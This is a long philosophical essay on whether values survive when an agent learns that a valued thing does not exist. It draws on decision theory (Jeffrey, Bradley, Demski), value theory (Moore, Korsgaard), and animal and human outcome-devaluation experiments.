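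But Savage's theory doesn't allow preferences about states. The applicant can't prefer a world in which the university is disposed to accept her, whether or not she applies. Someone who wants her patients to have a vital force probably has a preference of this kind. She could include the vital force among the consequences of her acts, but in Jeffrey's theory she can desire it directly. The drawback is that its desirability then looks like any other average.

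The values of worlds still contain useful information. Agent Two's values change whenever P changes and health stays the same, and never when only health changes. This is the earlier test for valuing something only as a means, applied to single worlds. But the test requires us to choose which features of the worlds to compare. Let M be the proposition that the vital force and health match, so that the patient has both or neither. P and M describe the four worlds as completely as P and H do. If we hold M fixed as true, Agent One values a strong vital force at 10 and a weak one at 0, so she seems to want the vital force for itself.

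That description of her is consistent with the four numbers, but it is perverse, because no physician hopes for matches. We rule it out because we know something about how physicians think, and that knowledge isn't contained in the values of worlds.

### When the set of worlds changes

A world settles every proposition in an agent's algebra, so changing the algebra changes what counts as a world, even if the change is only a refinement. Suppose the physician values "strong vital force and healthy" at 10, and then learns about immunity. She now values the version with immunity at 12 and the version without it at 8, and thinks them equally likely. The 10 used to be a fundamental desirability, but it is now a derived one. Her attitude to healthy patients may not have changed, since she only drew a new distinction.

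Elimination can also turn a derived desirability into a fundamental one. Before the discovery, Agent Two's 7.5 for health was an average over two worlds. If she drops the distinction between strong and weak vital forces, "the patient is healthy" becomes a single world and the 7.5 becomes a fundamental desirability, even though her preference for health has lost its original basis. If fundamental desires were terminal values, she could acquire a terminal value just by dropping a distinction.

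If she rules out P instead, the two remaining worlds are still equal in value. She therefore satisfies Bradley's condition, and by that standard her fundamental desires haven't changed. So an agent can keep all her fundamental desires among the remaining worlds and have no reason to choose one treatment over another.

One could try to avoid this by using worlds that settle every question, including those the physician has never thought of. Reading a chemistry book then couldn't add or remove a world. But she has no attitude towards differences she can't conceive of, so someone else would have to supply most of the values. Those values might help to model her choices, but they wouldn't be her desires.

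An agent may not have settled values even for the worlds she can conceive of. Bradley represents an undecided agent as a group of "avatars", each with definite attitudes, who disagree where she is undecided. In Strohmaier and Messerli's example, a student named Rory hasn't decided between two courses, so one avatar values biology at 10 and sociology at 5, while another reverses the numbers. A physician who has never imagined a healthy patient with a weak vital force could have Agents One and Two as her avatars. If she rules P out, one avatar prefers health by 10 points and the other is indifferent. Neither prefers sickness, so she can reasonably choose health without settling which of them she resembled more.

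### An algebra with no worlds in it

Bradley's definition also conflicts with the mathematics that usually supports Jeffrey's theory. In 1966 the mathematician Ethan Bolker proved which patterns of preference Jeffrey's probabilities and desirabilities can represent. His conditions require an atomless algebra, in which every proposition except the contradiction divides into more specific ones. "The patient recovers" divides into recovering today and recovering later, "today" divides into morning and afternoon, and so on without end. Bradley adopts Bolker's conditions in his 2007 paper, but such an algebra contains no single worlds to which he could assign fundamental desirabilities.

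An agent can have consistent desirabilities without basic desires. A day's average temperature is the average of the temperatures of its two halves, and the average for each half comes from two quarters. We can state the average for every stretch of time, however short, and check that the averages all agree, without mentioning the temperature at an instant. Similarly, each desirability in an atomless algebra is an average of others, which are themselves averages. Adding worlds as the most specific propositions would do little to supply basic desires, because each world would have probability 0 and therefore no desirability.

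Abram Demski, an AI researcher, defends this picture in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020). The paper argues against "reductive utility", the view that every world is a complete physical configuration of the universe and that an agent's preferences come from a computable function that gives each world a number. On that view, someone who values beauty needs a function that can detect beauty in a description of particles, and Agent Two needs one that tests for a vital force and never detects it. Demski finds it more plausible that people have expectations about propositions than that they have a function over whole worlds. An agent can evaluate "the patient recovers" without evaluating the complete history of the universe.

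Demski's example is a button that an agent can press on any day. A history is worth 10 if she ever presses the button and −10 if she never does. No program can always work out the value of an infinite history by reading it day by day, because a press could still come after any number of days without one. But the agent can easily keep an expected value up to date. Suppose she thinks she has a 10% chance of never pressing the button, a 45% chance of pressing it on the first day, and half the previous day's chance on each later day. Her expected value starts at 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8. It falls to about 6.4 after one day without a press and 3.8 after two.

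Vanessa Kosoy, another AI researcher, replied that this is at most the beginning of a solution to ontological crises, because a full solution would have to explain what language the agent forms her propositions in and how she revises their desirabilities. Kosoy also thinks utility functions can survive if they range over an everyday description of the world, with physics explaining in detail how everyday things behave. That is a reasonable way to protect someone's concern for people when she learns about quarks, but it wouldn't help Agent Two, because the mistake was in her everyday description.

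Demski answered that people switch between descriptions too freely for any single one to capture their values. An economist's talk of individual utility and a hippie's talk of good and bad energy cover largely different things, and reconciling the values in each would take philosophical work. Demski also argued that people can always add a new fact to a world they have imagined, as they did with atoms and quarks. This is a good argument against a bottom level of worlds, but it concerns adding detail, and the physician has to take something away. Even if she assigned 10 directly to P, with no worlds underneath, she still has to decide what to do when P is eliminated.

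Without worlds, we might look for propositions whose more specific versions are all equally good. Every version of P is worth 10 to Agent Two, however finely she divides it, while some versions of health are worth 10 to her and others 0. The reverse is true of Agent One. This test identifies both agents' terminal values correctly, even in an atomless algebra. It doesn't work for the mixed agent, who values the vital force partly for itself but prefers it to come with health. Also, probably nothing people actually want is equally good in every version.

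### Does any preference survive all information?

Bradley raised much the same doubt in 2017, in response to the economist Ken Binmore. As Bradley understands him, Binmore calls a preference intrinsic if nothing the agent could learn would change it. In a passage quoted by Strohmaier and Messerli, Bradley doubts that people have any such preferences. People generally want wealth, good looks and health, but not if these would get them killed out of envy. Even preferring chocolate ice cream to strawberry depends on beliefs, since someone would presumably change her order if she heard that the chocolate was poisoned.

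This fits well with Bradley's earlier paper. A world already settles whether the chocolate is poisoned and whether the neighbours are murderous, so nothing one could learn would reverse a preference between two worlds. Preferences between worlds therefore meet Binmore's standard, but only because worlds settle everything. Any preference that someone could express in a sentence leaves something unsettled and is open to revision, as is every preference in an atomless algebra.

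But a preference that depends on information needn't be instrumental. Binmore's standard is whether anything could ever outweigh or spoil what the person wants, and a terminal value can be outweighed, as in Yudkowsky's penicillin example.

### Preferences that rest on no other preference

Strohmaier and Messerli therefore define a preference as fundamental if no other preference grounds or justifies it. This definition treats a preference as a state of mind that can depend on other states of mind, and it doesn't mention worlds or resistance to information. Agent Two's desire for the vital force is fundamental by this definition, even though the vital force's desirability is an average. Agent One's desire for it isn't, because it depends on her desire for health. This definition is much closer to the ordinary idea of terminal value than Bradley's is.

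Information can change a preference of this kind without showing that the preference was instrumental. Strohmaier and Messerli imagine an outgoing person who loses all interest in social events after a letter tells them that someone they loved has died. The letter directly changes what the person wants, without giving any evidence that parties are less useful than they had thought. The chemistry book could have a similar effect on the physician if it left her too dispirited to care about her patients, which would be different from her learning that the tonic doesn't work.

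Strohmaier and Messerli use a regress argument to show that some preferences must be fundamental. If every preference depended on another, the chain would either go on forever or form a circle. They think an endless chain would require infinitely many preferences, which a finite brain can't store. Someone who prefers more money to less could be said to have infinitely many preferences, one for each pair of sums. This doesn't undermine the argument, because those preferences all depend on a single general one, where the chain would stop.

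Circles are harder to dismiss, because two preferences can sustain each other, so that a person who lost either would lose both. Strohmaier and Messerli reply that two preferences can't justify each other in this way. Suppose someone prefers a career in philosophy to one in finance because she prefers thought to money. If she then says that she prefers thought to money because she prefers philosophy to finance, she hasn't justified either preference. (They note that the philosopher Gilbert Harman disagreed.) They add that in everyday life people often reach a preference they can't justify further. Suppose Rory prefers the smell of old books to Chanel No. 5. A second-hand copy of *Pippi Longstocking* that she loved as a child may have caused this preference, but it isn't her reason for it.

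If the argument works, it shows that each person has at least one fundamental preference, but not which one or whether it concerns anything important. If it fails, we would have to think of desires as a network in which none is fundamental. Strohmaier and Messerli accept that one could still describe changes that begin with a desire and spread through such a network. But it would be harder to state the claim that an agent keeps her ends when she loses a means, because the chain of means and ends would have no last step to check.

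Strohmaier and Messerli raise a version of the problem about finer distinctions for their own criterion. We can divide the smell of old books into the smells of leather, glue and damp paper, and Rory's desirability for the whole is an average over these. By their criterion, this matters only if her general preference depends on preferences she has about the parts. If she discovers that she only ever liked the leather, her liking for the smell of old books depended on that. If she has no separate feelings about leather and glue, we have refined the algebra without finding a deeper preference. Someone could insist that there are always finer preferences underneath. Strohmaier and Messerli quote Dietrich and List, who answer a similar move by saying that it requires an agent to have beliefs and preferences about far more alternatives than is psychologically plausible.

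The criterion still gives a strange result for Agent Two if she drops the distinction and goes on preferring health. She used to prefer health because she desired the vital force. Now that this desire is gone, no other preference grounds or justifies her preference for health, so it counts as fundamental. Agent One's preference for health, which never depended on anything else, also counts as fundamental. To tell the two agents apart, we would have to know what each wanted before she read the chemistry book.

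## Which kinds of valuing are neither terminal nor instrumental?

Even if we knew exactly why an agent wanted something, we might not be able to say whether she wanted it as a means or for its own sake. Suppose a pilgrim treasures a strip of linen that a hermit saint supposedly touched. She then reads a careful history of the legend and concludes that a medieval writer invented the saint. The linen hasn't changed, but her new picture of the world has no saint in it, so it cannot include P, the proposition that the saint touched this cloth.

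What happens to the value she gave to P depends on why she treasured the cloth, and several of the likely reasons don't fit well as either terminal or instrumental valuing.

### Signs of good news

She may have been glad to have the relic because of what it indicated. Suppose that, in the legend, the hermit foresaw which families would prosper and touched only their linen, but his touch didn't cause them to prosper. If she thinks her family has a 90% chance of prospering given P and a 30% chance given not-P, and she values prosperity at 10 and hardship at 0, then P is worth 9 to her and not-P is worth 3.

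Agent One had the same numbers for the vital force, which she took to be a cause of health. Jeffrey's formula treats signs and causes alike. The pilgrim also passes the test for valuing something only as a means, because she wouldn't care about the touch if she already knew how her family would fare. But she never thought of the touch as a means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) has a more everyday example, in which a medical test shows that a patient is healthy. The result is good, but it doesn't make the patient healthy. Tucker, in *The Pen, the Dress, and the Coat* (2016), calls this "signatory value" and treats it as neither instrumental value nor value as an end.

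The difference matters for what she does. If the cloth protected her family, she would have a reason to keep the moths off it. If it is only a sign, she could burn it and leave their prospects exactly as they were. (Causal decision theorists, Joyce among them, depart from Jeffrey for this sort of reason. They assess an act by what it would bring about and not by what it would indicate.)

Losing a sign therefore does less damage than losing a means. Prosperity is still worth 10 points more to her than hardship, and none of her ways of pursuing it has turned out to be useless, but she has lost a forecast. If she was certain of P, and 60% of families like hers prosper according to parish records, her expectation falls from 9 points to 6. (The 30% came from the legend, so she shouldn't apply it to her family now.) That could still affect her plans. For example, if she saved little because she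 trusted the relic, she should now save more. A new sign would be worth looking for only if she would act on it.

### Parts of a whole

Suppose instead that she treasures the cloth for what it adds to her prayers. She wants to pray before something that the saint really touched, and values doing so at 10. Praying before an ordinary cloth is worth 1 to her, because the hour is peaceful. A cloth that the saint touched but nobody prays before is worth 0. So she values the touch neither for itself nor for any further effect.

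G. E. Moore discussed wholes of this kind in *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the opening chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903). His example is the awareness of a beautiful object. He thought that a beautiful object has little or no value if nobody is aware of it, and that awareness of an object often has little value. But he thought awareness of a beautiful object has great value. He called a whole "organic" if its value differs from the sum of the values of its parts.

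Moore distinguished a part of a good from a means to it, although the good can't exist without either. A means is necessary only because of how nature happens to work, so if we imagine it gone and its effect still there, we have lost nothing of value. But when a part is gone, what remains isn't the thing we valued.

Treating the touch as a means would therefore give the wrong answer. Suppose the pilgrim was 90% confident of P. Praying before the cloth was then worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 1 = 9.1 points, compared with 0 for not praying. Once she rules P out, it is worth 1. The other 8.1 points are lost and don't transfer to her prayers or to anything else, so it would be a mistake to tell her that her prayers were all that mattered and that she still has them.

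Some philosophers think a person's good consists largely of such wholes. *On 'Hybrid' Theories of Personal Good* (Hurka 2019) discusses theories that equate it with a combination such as pleasure together with knowledge. On such a theory, a scholar who spent thirty happy years writing the hermit's biography had much less of the good than she believed, even during those years. Her pleasure was real, but she didn't know most of what she thought she knew about him.

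Elimination can also remove something bad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Value Theory* illustrates Moore's view with pleasure at someone's suffering, where the pleasure is good but is part of a bad whole. If the pilgrims used to enjoy the story of how the hermit's persecutors burned, they can take some comfort in learning that nobody burned, although enjoying an imaginary burning may not be admirable either.

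### Valuing something on a condition

In *Two distinctions in goodness* (1983), Christine Korsgaard argued that people often confuse two questions about value. The first is where a thing's value comes from. Its value is intrinsic if the thing has it in itself, and extrinsic if it comes from elsewhere. The second is how we value the thing. Its value is final if we value it for its own sake, and instrumental if we value it for the sake of something else. Korsgaard's final value corresponds to what I have been calling terminal value.

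Korsgaard thought that something we want for its own sake need not have its value in itself. Philosophers' usual contrast between "intrinsic" and "instrumental" assumes that it must. Her example, which Tucker quotes, is a mink coat. People who want one won't accept a plastic parka instead, even if it keeps the cold out better, so they don't want the coat only as a means to warmth. But nobody would care about coats if people didn't feel the cold. People who want a mink coat therefore want it for its own sake, on the condition that coats are useful.

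We could describe the praying pilgrim in this way too. Hurka's earlier paper *Two Kinds of Organic Unity* (1998) compares Moore's account of wholes with the one Korsgaard defends. For Moore, prayer before the cloth is worth 1 whether or not the saint is real, and the combination of prayer and touch adds another 9. On Korsgaard's account, the prayer itself is worth 10 if the saint is real and 1 if he isn't. The total is the same on both accounts, so she loses the same amount whichever we use.

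Conditions do affect whether losing P leaves her with an unsatisfied desire. *Structures of Dynamic Desire* (2009), a blog post, gives the example of someone who wants an exotic fruit and expects it to taste good. She may want both to eat the fruit and for it to be tasty, so that a bland one leaves her desire unsatisfied. She may want it on the condition that it is tasty, so that finding it bland cancels her desire. Or her expectation may simply have caused her to want the fruit, in which case even a bland one satisfies her desire, though she may not want another.

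Suppose the pilgrim loses the cloth to a richer bidder at auction, then reads in the history book that the saint never existed. If she wanted to own a cloth that the saint had touched, this is more bad news, because nobody can ever own one. If she wanted this cloth on the condition that he had touched it, she learns that she missed nothing. If the legend only caused her to love the cloth, she has still lost something she wanted.

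A conditional desire is therefore an exception to the pattern we saw with Agent Two, who still wanted there to be a vital force. The pilgrim wanted the cloth only if the story was true, so when its value lapses without passing to anything else, she has no reason to look for a replacement.

Sometimes people value something only on the condition that they continue to want it. In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, Bykvist (2007) describes a bachelor who favours being married only if he would still favour it once he was married. Someone who thinks marriage is sacred doesn't set this condition, because they think the ideal holds whether or not people continue to care about it. A pilgrim who asks her family to bury her with the relic could hold either attitude. She might add that they needn't do it if she stops caring about the saint. Or she might regard losing her devotion as a calamity and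 deny that her later indifference should cancel the request.

### Valuing an object for its history

Most people who treasure a relic would probably say that they treasure the object itself, because of who touched it. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999), in *A Distinction in Value*, defend this kind of valuing with the example of a dress that belonged to Princess Diana. They argue that her admirers need not value the dress only as a means of feeling connected to her, since a wish for connection may explain how they came to value it without being what they value it for. They also mention an untouched wilderness, which we could value even if we could never visit it.

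Kagan (1998), in *Rethinking intrinsic value*, suggests that an object's value for its own sake may depend partly on its usefulness. His best-known example is the pen with which Abraham Lincoln signed the Emancipation Proclamation. Its important use is long past, but one could reasonably value the pen for its own sake because of that use.

This is terminal valuing by the usual definition, but unlike Agent Two, the pilgrim still has the thing she valued after elimination. She valued the cloth for its own sake, and no examination of it would reveal any change, but she has lost the feature she valued it for. Her case also differs from an ordinary mistake about an object's history. If a museum found that Lincoln had signed with a different pen, a collector could transfer her interest to that one. The pilgrim can't look for the right cloth, because the saint never touched any.

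The cloth has another history, though. Perhaps pilgrims carried it through plagues and wept over it for six hundred years, and the book that disproved the saint confirms this. To find out whether she already valued that history, we could ask whether she would have preferred this cloth to one the saint had also touched but that had spent those centuries in a drawer. If she would have, part of the cloth's value survives. If not, and she now treasures it because of the pilgrims, she has probably acquired a new value.

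Tucker denies that the pen or the dress has final value. The pen matters because of what Lincoln did with it, and that matters because emancipation was good. So the pen's value depends on the value of something else, and Tucker thinks final value can't. Tucker says such objects have sentimental value, meaning the power to arouse a particular person's feelings, and that this is neither final nor instrumental.

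Much of this dispute is about what is really valuable, not what people value, but it has practical consequences for the pilgrim. If she valued the cloth because the saint had touched it, the history book has removed her reason. If she valued it for its power to move her, she can't tell from the book whether that value has gone. She would have to open the case and look, and she may well find that the cloth still moves her.

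### Would a more complex proposition help?

A defender of the two-way division could reply that each of these cases is really terminal valuing of a more complex proposition. The pilgrim values the proposition that she prays before something the saint touched. The admirer of Diana's dress values the proposition that a dress which belonged to Diana exists. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen call this the "reduction manoeuvre", and note that Kagan thought it might well succeed. The manoeuvre suits Jeffrey's theory, in which agents desire propositions rather than objects.

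Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen object that this view gets the explanation backwards. If it is good that the wilderness exists, that is because the wilderness is valuable. They also think that a valuable object can call for responses other than preferring that it exist. They quote Elizabeth Anderson, who points out that a person may love someone who is gravely ill and wish for them to die quickly. So loving someone can't be the same as wanting them to go on living.

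I think this is a good account of caring about something, but it doesn't refute the reply. Even someone who loves a dying friend has to choose between treatments, which requires preferences about outcomes. A decision theorist can use propositions to describe those preferences without claiming that love consists only of preferences.

The reply works well for some of these cases. A sign needs no complex proposition, since the pilgrim's terminal value was her family's prosperity. Her prayers need only a conjunction, and the value that survives is the 1 point she gives to praying before an ordinary cloth. Choosing a proposition is much harder for an object valued for its history. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen ask whether the good state is that the dress exists or that it continues to exist now that it is here. Perhaps it is instead bad if the dress ceases to exist, or only if someone destroys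 it on purpose.

The choice matters a great deal when P disappears. The table gives four propositions that the pilgrim might have valued for their own sakes.

| Proposition she values | Once she gives up the saint | What she has reason to do |
|---|---|---|
| People look after a cloth that the saint touched | It can't be true | Nothing |
| If the saint touched this cloth, people look after it | It is true whatever she does | Nothing |
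| People look after this cloth | It can still be true or false | Go on guarding the cloth |
| She looks after something that a holy person touched | It can still be true | Look for another relic |

While she was certain that the saint had touched the cloth, and had no other relic, all four gave her a reason to guard it. All four are also terminal values. But after the discovery they lead her to do different things, and they disagree about how bad the news is. If she gives 10 points to looking after a cloth that the saint touched, she drops from 10 to 0. If she gives them to the "if" version instead, she stays at 10. (Even that isn't quite a conditional desire, because it treats the saint's non-existence as a success, whereas a cancelled desire is neither satisfied nor thwarted.)

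So on this reply we can still call all these cases "terminal", but the label no longer determines what happens to the value. That depends on which proposition we choose, and her past behaviour with the cloth doesn't determine that choice.

We can narrow the choice by asking about cases in which the saint was real. If she would have kept guarding the cloth after learning that it was a later copy, she probably values the cloth itself. If she would have swapped it for a better-attested relic of another saint, she probably wants contact with some holy person. But to decide between the two propositions in the table that give her nothing to do, we would have to ask how she would feel if the saint had never existed, and the division between means and ends was supposed to help us answer that question.

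## Do animals and people keep means and ends apart?

An experimenter can test a rat for instrumental valuing by spoiling the thing it has been working for and seeing whether it keeps working. This is possible even though a rat, unlike the pilgrim, can't answer questions about imaginary cases.

### Spoiling the food

Psychologists call this test outcome devaluation. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) describes the usual procedure. An experimenter trains a hungry rat to press a lever for food pellets. Then, away from the lever, she makes the pellets unattractive, either by letting the rat eat its fill or by making it ill after it eats them. Finally, she puts the rat back with the lever and counts its presses. No pellets come out at this stage, so the rat can't learn to press less by tasting them. It has to combine two things it already knows,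 that pressing produces pellets and that it no longer wants them. A rat that values pressing only as a means should press less.

Adams and Dickinson, in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981), reported that rats keep means and ends apart. Their hungry rats pressed a lever for one food and received a second food without having to press. The experimenters then taught some rats to dislike the first food and others to dislike the second, by injecting them with lithium chloride, which causes nausea, after they ate it. Rats that had learned to dislike the food they worked for pressed less than the others. Both groups had been ill, so a general loss of appetite can't explain the difference.

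In 1982 Adams varied the amount of training. Some rats had made 100 rewarded presses before he taught them to avoid the food, and others had made 500. The first group then pressed less, but the second kept pressing. According to *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task*, some later experiments have also found that long training makes rats less sensitive to devaluation, but others have not.

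Even a rat that passes the test may be able to reason through only a few steps. In 1992 Balleine trained rats that weren't hungry to press a lever for a new food, then tested them when they were hungry. They pressed more only if they had already tasted the food while hungry. So a rat can infer the value of pressing from the value of the food, but it seems to learn how valuable the food is when it's hungry by eating it in that state.

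### A number with no record of its source

It would be a mistake to conclude that Adams's second group had come to love the lever for itself. A simpler explanation is that they had stopped consulting the outcome. Suppose a rat keeps a single number, q, for the value of pressing. It starts at 0, and after each press it moves a tenth of the way towards r, the value of what the rat has just received:

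new q = q + 0.1 × (r − q)

If a pellet is worth 10, q is 1 after the first press, 1.9 after the second and almost 10 after the fiftieth. Researchers call this model-free learning, because it needs no model of what the lever does. A rat with such a model can instead plan by calculating the value of pressing whenever it needs to, from the probability that a pellet will follow and the pellet's current value. This calculation is much the same as Jeffrey's formula.

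Now suppose that illness lowers the value of a pellet from 10 to −5. The planning rat immediately values pressing at −5 and does something else. The other rat still has a stored value of almost 10, since it has not pressed the lever in the meantime. Nothing in that number shows whether it came from sugar, cheese or water, so a change in the value of sugar can't reach it. It would fall quickly if the rat pressed, ate and felt sick, but the experimenter has made sure that this can't happen. (Pressing without any reward lowers the number too, but it does so equally for rats that still like their pellets, which is why the experiment needs a comparison group.)

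Many psychologists think animals have both systems and that repetition shifts control from planning to habit. On their usual account, a habit is a direct link from a situation to a response rather than a stored value, so the sight of the lever triggers a press.

Either version causes trouble for the argument about what happens to a lost means. Suppose our physician has given the tonic so often that she now relies on a stored value for it. Sixty per cent of her patients recover whether they take it or not, and a recovery is worth 10, so the stored value stays at around 6. She has never tried withholding the tonic, so the stored value for that is still 0. When she reads the chemistry book, neither number changes. She goes on reaching for the bottle, and each recovery helps to keep the 6 in place. The tonic's value hasn't lapsed, as it would for a planner, but she doesn't want people to drink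 tonic for its own sake either. (Programmers train some machines with rules of this kind, which raises the same question about machines.)

Changing the setting is one way to tell a habit from an end. In a field experiment that de Wit and colleagues describe, the strength of people's habit of eating popcorn at the cinema predicted how much stale popcorn they ate in a cinema, but not how much they ate in a meeting room. Someone who valued popcorn for itself would presumably want it in both places and prefer it fresh.

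The physician's discovery also differs from devaluation, because she still wants her patients to be healthy and has only stopped believing that the tonic helps. In a second test, which is closer to her case, the experimenter leaves the reward as attractive as before but makes responding prevent its delivery. An animal acting from habit should keep responding anyway. Neither test involves full elimination, though, because the rat's picture of the world still includes levers and pellets.

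### Five attempts to give people habits

For a long time, only one experiment had shown that extra training makes people insensitive to devaluation. In 2009, Tricomi and colleagues trained 31 people to press keys for two snacks, some for one day and others for three. They then let each person eat one of the snacks until they were tired of it. Afterwards, the one-day group pressed less for that snack, while the three-day group kept pressing. Between 2011 and 2016, de Wit and colleagues tried five times to produce the same effect, twice by closely repeating Tricomi's experiment.

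| People | What they worked for | How it lost its value | Training compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | Avoiding a shock to either wrist | The experimenter disconnected one wrist | 2 or 33 trials per signal |
| 72 | Avoiding a loud noise in either ear | The experimenter removed one earpiece | 4, 48 or 96 trials per signal |
| 43 | Four kinds of coin | A "stock market crash" made two kinds worthless | 32 or 160 trials per signal |
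| 64 | M&Ms and corn chips | Participants ate one until they wanted no more | About 1,900 or 8,600 presses |
| 51 | M&Ms and popcorn | Participants ate one until they wanted no more | About 2,100 or 11,400 presses |

In all five experiments, people reduced their responses more for outcomes they no longer wanted than for those they still wanted. In the first, they cut their responses by 74% for the disconnected wrist and by 2% for the other. But in every experiment people kept responding to some extent for the unwanted outcome, especially in the two with snacks. In the first of those, pressing for the snack people were tired of fell by an average of only 0.24 presses a second in the one-day group and 0.40 in the three-day group. The amount of training made no reliable difference in any of the five experiments. The second came closest to showing an effect, but the people with the most training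 were, if anything, more flexible than those with a moderate amount. In each of the last three, the data favoured extra training having no effect by roughly four to one.

People who had pressed a key 11,400 times still cut back on the snack they were tired of, while Adams's rats had stopped adjusting after 500 pellets. This is surprising if habit depends only on the number of repetitions. But the rats had one lever and one food, and rats given a choice between two responses stay sensitive to the outcome even after long training. The instructions may also have reminded people to think about what they were doing. Researchers in the snack experiments told participants every day that they needn't press for food they didn't want, whereas Tricomi's participants heard this only on the first day. Three days is also a short time to form a habit. In one diary study, people took 66 days on average,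 with a range from 18 to 254.

Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, used the second kind of test, changing the rules so that responding prevented the reward, but this didn't reveal habits from extra training either. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, argue that a deliberate action can look like a habit when an experimenter fails to devalue the outcome properly. For example, a participant who has eaten a bowl of M&Ms may still want more later, so she still has a good reason to press the key.

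Persistence can also come from poor planning rather than a strong habit. After long training, people with obsessive-compulsive disorder kept responding to a harmless signal more than other people did. A later brain-imaging study found unusual activity in a region that researchers associate with planning but no difference in the regions they associate with habit, which suggests that faster habit formation may not be the cause. In separate work, researchers used people's choices in a two-step game to estimate how much each person relied on planning and how much on stored values. Only the planning estimate predicted who would stop working for a devalued outcome. Stored values may explain the behavior of rats that have pressed one lever for weeks, but nobody has shown that they explain much of what people do in these experiments.

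At least in the laboratory, then, people put less effort into a means when they know that its outcome has lost its value, though they don't always drop it altogether. That gives the argument about lost means some support, but the experimenters told people which wrist was safe and which coins were worthless, or let them eat until they were full. Dropping a means is harder when nobody points out which of your routines depended on what you have lost.

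### When a means becomes an end

In *Premise one*, an essay on how human values change, Ammann (2023) imagines someone who wants a yellow box only because she thinks it has chocolates in it, and who loses interest when she finds it empty. She has wanted the box for only an afternoon, but many writers have thought that people who want a means for long enough begin to want it for its own sake.

In *Utilitarianism*, the nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill says that money is originally no more desirable than "any heap of glittering pebbles", and that people want it for what it will buy. But they associate it so closely with the things it buys that some come to want it intensely for itself. Mill thinks power and fame work similarly, and that a means can come to matter more to a person than anything it was a means to. He gives the same account of virtue, which he thinks people first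 value because it leads to happiness and may later value for its own sake.

Mill needed this account because he held that people ultimately desire only happiness. He therefore says that money and virtue become parts of a person's happiness. This is hard to accept, because by happiness he meant pleasure and the absence of pain, and a coin can't be part of a pleasant feeling. But one can reject this claim and still accept that people come to value for its own sake what they first valued as a means. Suppose a woman learned to be honest because she thought God rewarded honesty, and after forty years hates lying for its own sake. If she stops believing in God, she loses her original reason to be honest but still hates lying.

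*The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, by the psychologist Gordon Allport (1937), made this kind of change the basis of a theory of personality. Allport opposed psychologists who traced every adult motive back to a few instincts. He accepted that motives have a history but denied that they still depend on it, just as a tree is no longer nourished by the seed it grew from. In one of his examples, a man first goes to sea to earn a living, becomes a rich banker and still longs for the sea. In another, a mother looks after an unwanted child because she fears the neighbours and the law and hopes for support in old age. The child grows up to be a criminal who drains her savings, and the neighbours now criticise her for indulging him. She stands by him even though none of the outcomes she was counting on has come about.

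Allport's evidence is mixed, and some of it shows only that habits persist. In one experiment, rats scratched their ears because of an irritating substance, and a month later, when their ears had healed, they still scratched far more than other rats. This gives us no reason to think they wanted to scratch. The sailor who became a banker is a better example, because he misses the sea even when there is no ship in front of him to trigger a habit. So is a musician who longs for an instrument after months away from it. Even so, Allport doesn't rule out that the sailor liked the sea from his first voyage and would have gone without pay. In that case he was always a mixed agent, and making money only removed one of his two reasons for sailing.

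A more recent theory tries to state when the change happens. Kruglanski, Fishbach and colleagues (2018), in *A structural model of intrinsic motivation*, propose that people experience an activity as its own end when they have mentally fused it with its goal. They list four things that encourage this:

- the activity and the goal have often gone together
- each is uniquely connected with the other
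- they resemble each other
- the goal arrives soon after the activity

Fusion comes in degrees, so on this theory there is no sharp line between wanting something as a means and wanting it for itself. For example, most people who enjoy their jobs would stop going to work if they were no longer paid.

In *It's about time* (2018), Woolley and Fishbach paid people to read an excerpt from a book and promised some of them an immediate bonus and others a bonus in a month. Fishbach and Woolley report in *The structure of intrinsic motivation* that those who expected the immediate bonus found the excerpt more interesting and enjoyable, and were more inclined to go on reading in their free time. The result fits the theory, since the only planned difference was how closely the reward followed the reading. But it may show only that people who are pleased about money attribute some of that pleasure to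 the book. Liking an excerpt more for a few minutes is also very different from the sailor's love of the sea.

Fusion and Allport's autonomy can differ in what happens when a goal disappears. An autonomous motive should survive the loss of its original goal, but a fused one might not, because the person experiences the two as a single thing. Some of the experiments in Fishbach and Woolley's review suggest that fused motives can be fragile. In one, researchers gave children a booklet that combined reading with colouring, and removing either activity made the children less interested in the other. In a 1973 experiment, children who had received an award for drawing drew much less once they no longer expected one. But some people who had been paid to exercise kept exercising more after the payments ended. So repeatedly pairing an activity with a reward can give a person a new end, but it can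 also weaken one she already had.

The formal test of whether someone values P only as a means doesn't work for a believer who is certain that nobody is saved without grace. If Kruglanski and colleagues are right, a unique connection of this sort, the second item on the list, is also one of the things that lead people to stop separating the means from the goal. The test therefore gives no result in some of the cases where people are most likely to have merged the two kinds of valuing.

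If means can become ends, it matters when an agent loses P, as well as why she first wanted it. A physician who stops believing in the vital force in her first year may be exactly like Agent One. After thirty years of protecting it, she may have become a mixed agent without noticing, and she would then lose something she can't recover by returning to her original reasons.

### People who leave a religion

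Losing a religious faith can take away something a person had built their life around, which none of these experiments does. In *Religious residue* (2021), the psychologist Daryl Van Tongeren and colleagues compared people who had left a religion with believers and with people who had never been religious.

Their first study covered 3,071 people in the United States, the Netherlands and Hong Kong, about 21% of whom had once been religious but no longer were. Participants answered questions about their religious beliefs and practices, how helpful they were to other people, and whether they would rather do well themselves or see everyone in a group do well. In all three places, believers scored highest on several of these measures, people who had left religion scored in between, and people who had never been religious scored lowest. Van Tongeren calls this position between the two groups a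 "psychological middle ground", as quoted in the John Templeton Foundation's *Here's How Religion Imprints Us Even When We Walk Away*.

The second study repeated this with 1,626 people from the same places and let them act on their answers by donating part of their payment to Save the Children and volunteering 5 to 15 minutes for another survey. Believers donated more than people who had left, who donated more than those who had never believed. The pattern for time was different. Among those who agreed to the extra survey, believers offered more minutes than either of the other groups.

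The third study used annual surveys of registered voters in New Zealand from 2009 to 2017, with 31,604 participants. Religious people were about twice as likely as others to volunteer. People who left their religion were much more likely to keep volunteering than to stop.

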